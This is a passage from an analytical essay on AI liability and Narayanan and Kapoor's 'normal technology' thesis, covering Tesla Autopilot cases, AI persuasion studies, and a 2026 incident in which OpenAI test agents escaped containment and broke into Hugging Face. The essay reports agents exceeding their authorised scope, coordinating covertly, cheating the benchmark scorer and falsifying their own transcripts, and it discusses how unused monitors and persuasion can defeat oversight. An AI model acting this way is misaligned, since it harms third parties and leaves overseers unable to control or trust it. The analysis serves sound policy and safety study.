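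The verdict fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool. McGee was at fault for how he used the tool, and Tesla was at fault for selling one that encouraged that use. But the case is weaker support for their claim that the market punishes carelessness, because the verdict came more than six years after the crash and the sum is small for a company of Tesla's size. The sum may also be reduced. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report in Chinese, describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another case in September.

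Even with cars, it can be hard to tell who caused what. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reported that the family of a 76-year-old woman had sued both Tesla and the driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home. But federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Anyone relying on the driver's account alone would have blamed the wrong cause, though the finding doesn't settle whether the design was defective.

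### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their counter-example. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on these algorithms. The market did little to reward restraint, and regulators were slow to act.

One reason for the difference is that a car crash has a time, a place and a victim, whereas researchers still dispute whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms people attribute to them. Another is that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider manufacturers responsible for safety. The jury in Miami could hold Tesla partly responsible for a driver's inattention because that attitude had changed.

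Some harms from AI will be easy to trace, like car accidents, and others will be hard to trace, like the harms of social media. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong customer leaves a record of its mistake. A chatbot that slowly feeds a lonely user's delusions may leave no proof that it caused the harm. In their September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that harms of this kind, including "AI psychosis", had surprised most observers. They propose collecting evidence early and requiring companies to be open about how people use their products. This would help future claimants more than people already harmed.

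### Why they preferred resilience to liability

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow Marchant and Stevens's scheme of four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution apply before any harm occurs, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they suit AI badly because nobody can foresee its risks well enough. They rate liability, which applies after harm occurs, higher, but point out that causes are often uncertain and that the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. The three attorneys general who supported Tesla made much the same point about innovation.

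Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage. Their examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reporting of failures and more technical expertise in government. They expect these measures to help however AI develops. They also favour releasing models openly and spreading oversight among several regulators, but concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

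Resilience doesn't settle who is liable, though. A hospital with good backups recovers quickly from an agent that deletes its records, but someone still has to pay for the cancelled operations. Narayanan and Kapoor say little in the essay about who that should be. They do warn against making model developers responsible for risks that depend on how other companies use a general-purpose model, since developers can't foresee every use. That is fair when a deployer has ignored clear limits, but as a general rule it could let developers avoid responsibility for a badly designed product, as Tesla tried to do by blaming McGee. In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor gave liability a larger role.

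### Objections from both sides

In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of education technology, credits Narayanan and Kapoor with resisting hype but thinks they concede too much by calling AI "normal". In her view, describing AI as the latest in a line of mundane technologies presents progress as inevitable. She draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America, and asks for an analysis of who holds power.

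"Mundane" is a misreading. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that normal technologies can have large and unpredictable effects, and they reject the idea that technology determines its own course. They suggest that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear what they were arguing against. Watters also says that AI still doesn't work as advertised, which is too sweeping now that agents can do a day's skilled programming. Her question about power is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we" should remain in control of AI, but a patient whose insurer relies on a faulty forecast has no such control. They recognise this problem in their section on systemic risks, but when they discuss accidents they focus mostly on whether companies control their software and pay less attention to whether anyone controls those companies.

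In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor from the opposite direction. It agrees that safeguards are valuable while AI is near human level, but denies that they will hold once AI is far more capable unless it is aligned. It compares ordinary cybersecurity, where a good password stops a common thief, with espionage, where an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to make sure that its own staff are loyal. It argues that a system much cleverer than its supervisors would be more like the hostile state.

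The group also doubts that companies will be as patient as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It cites Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept using it afterward. This counts directly against the claim that badly behaved systems lose the chance to do more.

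Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. A cleverer model still needs someone to grant it money, permits or a laboratory, and defenders will have capable models too. In the guide they said this would hold even if AI began improving itself. Narayanan was more guarded at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and the gains compound. He added that he wasn't losing sleep over it. In October he defended the essay on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

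That exception covers most of what worries the AI Futures Project. The group expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, and says its other disagreements largely follow from that. If the group's timing is right, the exception would apply within the period the essay covers.

The other dispute is over whether catastrophic misalignment is "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor use the word for a risk that may turn out to be zero once people know more. An example is the asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. They say nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation wouldn't remove the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war also depend on unknown facts and vary widely, in one case by a factor of ten. It adds that in early 2020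 many people dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative when they should have been preparing for it.

The AI Futures Project is right that the difference is one of degree. But it admits to inferring that Narayanan and Kapoor advise neglecting such risks, and they in fact recommend research to reduce the uncertainty, as well as defences that would help if the danger is real. The main disagreement is over restricting access to powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and they don't consider a speculative risk sufficient reason for it.

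### The persuasion prediction

Safeguards that depend on people fail if an AI system can persuade those people to abandon them. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and said that controlling AI would be much easier if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. They reasoned that people are already close to the limit of persuasive ability, and that a machine's speed gives it no advantage in most kinds of work. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level.

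*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after an online chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

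In another experiment, participants chatted with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The prediction still stands as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. They had already discussed an earlier study in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, calling the cost small and noting that people often donate voluntarily. By that standard, giving up a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence that people acted against their self-interest, and someone who wants to help children may be glad to have given. Hackenburg and colleagues also detected no lasting effect when they offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

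The reasoning behind the prediction has not held up. The debaters were trained and well paid to win, so human skill was evidently not near the limit, at least for changing opinions in text. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor had said their prediction might need to allow for minor human limits such as impatience, but an AI system trying to persuade someone would not normally have to slow down.

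The condition about self-interest also makes the prediction less useful for judging control. Suppose an agent asks an engineer for wider access and gives her a dozen false reasons why the request is routine. If she agrees, she is not knowingly acting against her own interests, but the safeguard has still failed. Participants in the experiments were poor at spotting falsehoods, and the number of inaccurate claims a persuader made had almost no bearing on whether they felt lied to. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy these systems. A deployer could start by limiting how much an agent may write to the person who approves its requests, and by having someone else check its claims.

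## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and liability for agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it left off monitoring that it used on much of its other work. Hundreds of its agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models and datasets. This was a loss-of-control incident, meaning an AI system took consequential actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face had no part in the test, whereas in the Tesla case a jury had to divide the fault between a driver and a manufacturer.

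### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a program and bring back a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI wanted to learn what the models could do so that it could choose safeguards for release, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended each agent to work alone and offline, but agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, and then a way onto the internet.

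METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

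The agents had already worked out the flags by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they got the flags, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

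Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, according to Klonick (2026) in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, reported it to law enforcement and suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. On July 19, activity inside OpenAI's systems set off an alarm there. OpenAI's staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

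OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal system they were using. Security staff fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume, but those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The agents then broke in again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

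METR's evidence covers the agents much better than the company. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope, so nearly everything the public knows about the company's security failures comes from the company itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

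### Alignment or basic security

Many AI safety researchers read the incident as a failure of alignment, and the agents' own reasoning supports this reading. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. Another held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded cheating, and that cheating had become more common during the run. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

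Security specialists mostly blamed poor precautions. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, whom Klonick quotes, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". OpenAI's findings support this. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

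The agents tried to break in because of bad alignment and succeeded because of bad security. Neither excuses OpenAI, which trained the model and decided what to monitor. The dispute matters more for what companies should do next. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Monitoring would have had to catch them, since it took only one agent to start the main message board.

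### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on September 14, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) took a middle position. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this clear. This is firmer than their view in 2025, when they preferred resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, that known methods would have prevented the attack, and that such incidents are "primarily a security story". But they disagree that companies need only apply 30-year-old security practices to a new kind of software. In their view, agents need AI control, meaning limits, monitoring and other safeguards that do not depend on the system behaving well. They say this problem is not solved, and that companies will keep control of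 more capable agents only if they invest in it. They want research into better methods, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and changes inside companies so that staff adopt those tools. OpenAI's unused monitor illustrates the need for these organisational changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think additional money would do more good in control than in alignment. For this incident they are probably right, since a working monitor was available and alignment training had failed. But control can depend on alignment more than their division suggests. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only if the reasoning and the record of its actions are accurate. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. If agents became better at this, a company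 relying on those records would need another way to monitor them.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to safety risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular areas such as cybersecurity.

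The concession about development is the most damaging to their 2025 argument that risk comes mainly from deployment and that deployment is slow. OpenAI's main attacking model was for internal use only. No customer had to adopt it and no regulator had to approve it. Counting the test as a deployment could rescue the 2025 claim, since OpenAI had set its agents to work on real computers. But a company can set agents to work this way as soon as it has a working model, so the slow spread of technology would give everyone else little time to prepare.

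Narayanan and Kapoor's misplaced confidence in companies also weakens the lesson they drew from self-driving cars. They had argued that the market often rewards care, but a laboratory test has no passengers who can choose a safer competitor. OpenAI kept what it saved by leaving out a safeguard, while Hugging Face bore part of the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that much of their framework has held up, including the continuity hypothesis, their expectation that AI's dangers would grow gradually enough for people to see them coming. Agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. Kapoor and Narayanan credit AI safety advocates with keeping up the pressure on companies.

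The evidence for continuity is mixed. The public learned of the danger before a catastrophe, but only after the victim had detected it, and seven weeks after OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs. We can also learn little from this incident about any that never became public. Although the harm was small, Kapoor and Narayanan call for urgent work to help defenders, because they think agents may soon make widespread cyberattacks possible. They reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers, including biological and military ones.

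### Does the word "agent" hide the company?

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 checklist warned reporters against crediting software with agency. Klonick, a law professor, makes a similar charge against OpenAI. In her view, its July announcement described models so capable and "so relentlessly agentic" that they fought their way out, rather than a company that had weakened its own safeguards. The apology worked as an advertisement, and OpenAI offered its victim access to its defensive products. She thinks this framing pushes lawmakers towards the wrong remedies. The day after the announcement, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick would prefer incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards and liability for harm to third parties.

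Her criticism fits the July announcement better than the August report, in which OpenAI listed its unused monitors and the ignored warnings. Her summary, that "someone left the door open", is also too simple, because the agents got through partly by combining several software flaws that nobody had known about. But OpenAI could have watched the agents even without knowing about the flaws.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, a computer science student at Oxford, makes a philosophical version of the charge. It describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever their instructions and surroundings have set in motion. On this account, people can take responsibility for a plan because they can step back when it stops making sense, which models can't do. The agents that refused to join the attack are a problem for this view, because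 they appear to have questioned the plan. Archer could answer that they were only continuing a different story, about a well-behaved assistant, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against his view. Whether models can question a plan makes no difference to liability, though, because they can't pay damages either way.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier uses the legal meaning of "agent" to hold companies responsible for their AI. In law, an agent acts for another person, the principal, who is bound by what the agent does on the principal's behalf. Schneier says that software is the agent of whoever deploys it. Readers can therefore tell which company is responsible from "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face", but not from "An AI escaped", which doesn't use the word "agent".

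Taken literally, however, the legal comparison gives companies a way to avoid liability. An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, but often doesn't if the employee was pursuing their own purposes. OpenAI could argue, citing some of its agents' own reasoning, that they had left their assigned task. The victim of a human employee could still sue that employee, but Hugging Face can't sue a model, so the exception would leave nobody to compensate it. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule is safer because it makes companies liable for what their agents do, whether or not the agents kept to their task.

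Insisting on a responsible human risks blaming someone who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system, and often the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber.

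At OpenAI, the obvious people to blame would be the employee who saw the message board in May or the engineers who restarted the tests in July, but none of them decided to run the tests without monitoring. The company's new procedures could also expose the staff on call to blame. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. METR's investigators needed six days and a great deal of AI assistance to understand what the agents had done. Pausing by default protects the staff on call only if managers don't punish people for stopping expensive work. Making the company liable avoids some of these problems, because Hugging Face would not have to find the one employee who made the decisive mistake.

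### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face would do better to sue under the general law on accidents than under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act allows some victims to sue, but it is aimed at people who break into computers deliberately, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack.

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused it a loss. The lack of reasonable care would be the easiest to show, because OpenAI had a suitable monitor but didn't use it, and had seen agents reach the internet weeks earlier. OpenAI would reply that it had tested its isolation measures and that the agents had used unknown flaws. That might excuse the agents' escape, but not OpenAI's failure to monitor them. OpenAI could hardly argue that Hugging Face had accepted the risk, since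 Hugging Face had not joined the test.

Duty and loss would be harder to establish. Courts in many US states are reluctant to award damages for negligence without injury or property damage, and most of Hugging Face's costs were probably staff time and repairs. Congress could settle whether there is a duty. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a statutory duty of care, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

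Product liability focuses on a defect in the product rather than the company's conduct. Existing law generally covers products that a business sells or distributes, so it suited the Tesla case, where Tesla had sold the car, but is a poor fit for a model that OpenAI had not released. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and allow private lawsuits, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The bill defines "deployer" to include a developer that runs a system for its own commercial use, and it allows any person to be a claimant. That wording would help Hugging Face, but Hugging Face would still have to identify a defect in a model that OpenAI was deliberately running with reduced safeguards.

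A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives some guidance on defects. Courts would consider whether the developer had provided means of human control, safety and security protocols, and rigorous testing before deployment. In this case, testing before deployment caused the harm, so a court would have to consider how safely OpenAI had tested its model as well as whether it had tested it enough.

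Strict liability would make OpenAI pay even if it had been careful. American courts apply it to "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, usually only if the activity is uncommon and remains very dangerous even with reasonable care. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that the creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harms those models cause. The usual economic argument for strict liability is that a company liable only for negligence can ignore the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. If it also had to pay for the resulting harm, it would consider whether the test was worth running.

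Under existing law, Hugging Face's strong negligence claim would weaken a claim under the rule of strict liability for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care. If ordinary monitoring would have stopped the agents, the rule would not apply. Courts have also mostly used it for physical harm, and nobody was hurt. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would remove the need to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control, but only for catastrophic harm. The theft of a limited amount of private data would be unlikely to qualify.

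Narayanan and Kapoor might disagree with other supporters of liability about how that bill treats open models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the bill would make a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from anyone's use of the model for five years. Deployers would be exempt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open release, and in 2025 they warned against holding developers responsible for what other companies do with a general-purpose model. That warning does not apply to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was running its own model.

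All of these routes depend on the victim having evidence, and much of what Hugging Face could use against OpenAI comes from reports that OpenAI published or allowed. METR says its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and the threat of damages could have the same effect. Liability would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to report incidents. It also depends on the victim wanting to sue. Klonick reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded to the news by thanking the OpenAI team and calling the agents' autonomy "quite mind-blowing".

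### The SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) is the proposal that best fits the incident. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The outline includes mandatory incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

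The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. Hugging Face was a third party, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. OpenAI also could not defend itself under such a rule by arguing that its agents had strayed from their task, because the rule would cover unintended actions. It would apply whether the cause was bad alignment or bad security, and this incident involved both.

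The sponsors released the text on December 2, but only as a discussion draft, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer had said in November that they were still seeking advice on the wording. Maloy is the only Republican among them. The draft competes with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, which leaves almost no time to pass any of them. New liability rules also rarely apply to past events, so if Hugging Face wanted compensation for the July 2026 incident, it would probably have to sue for negligence under existing law.
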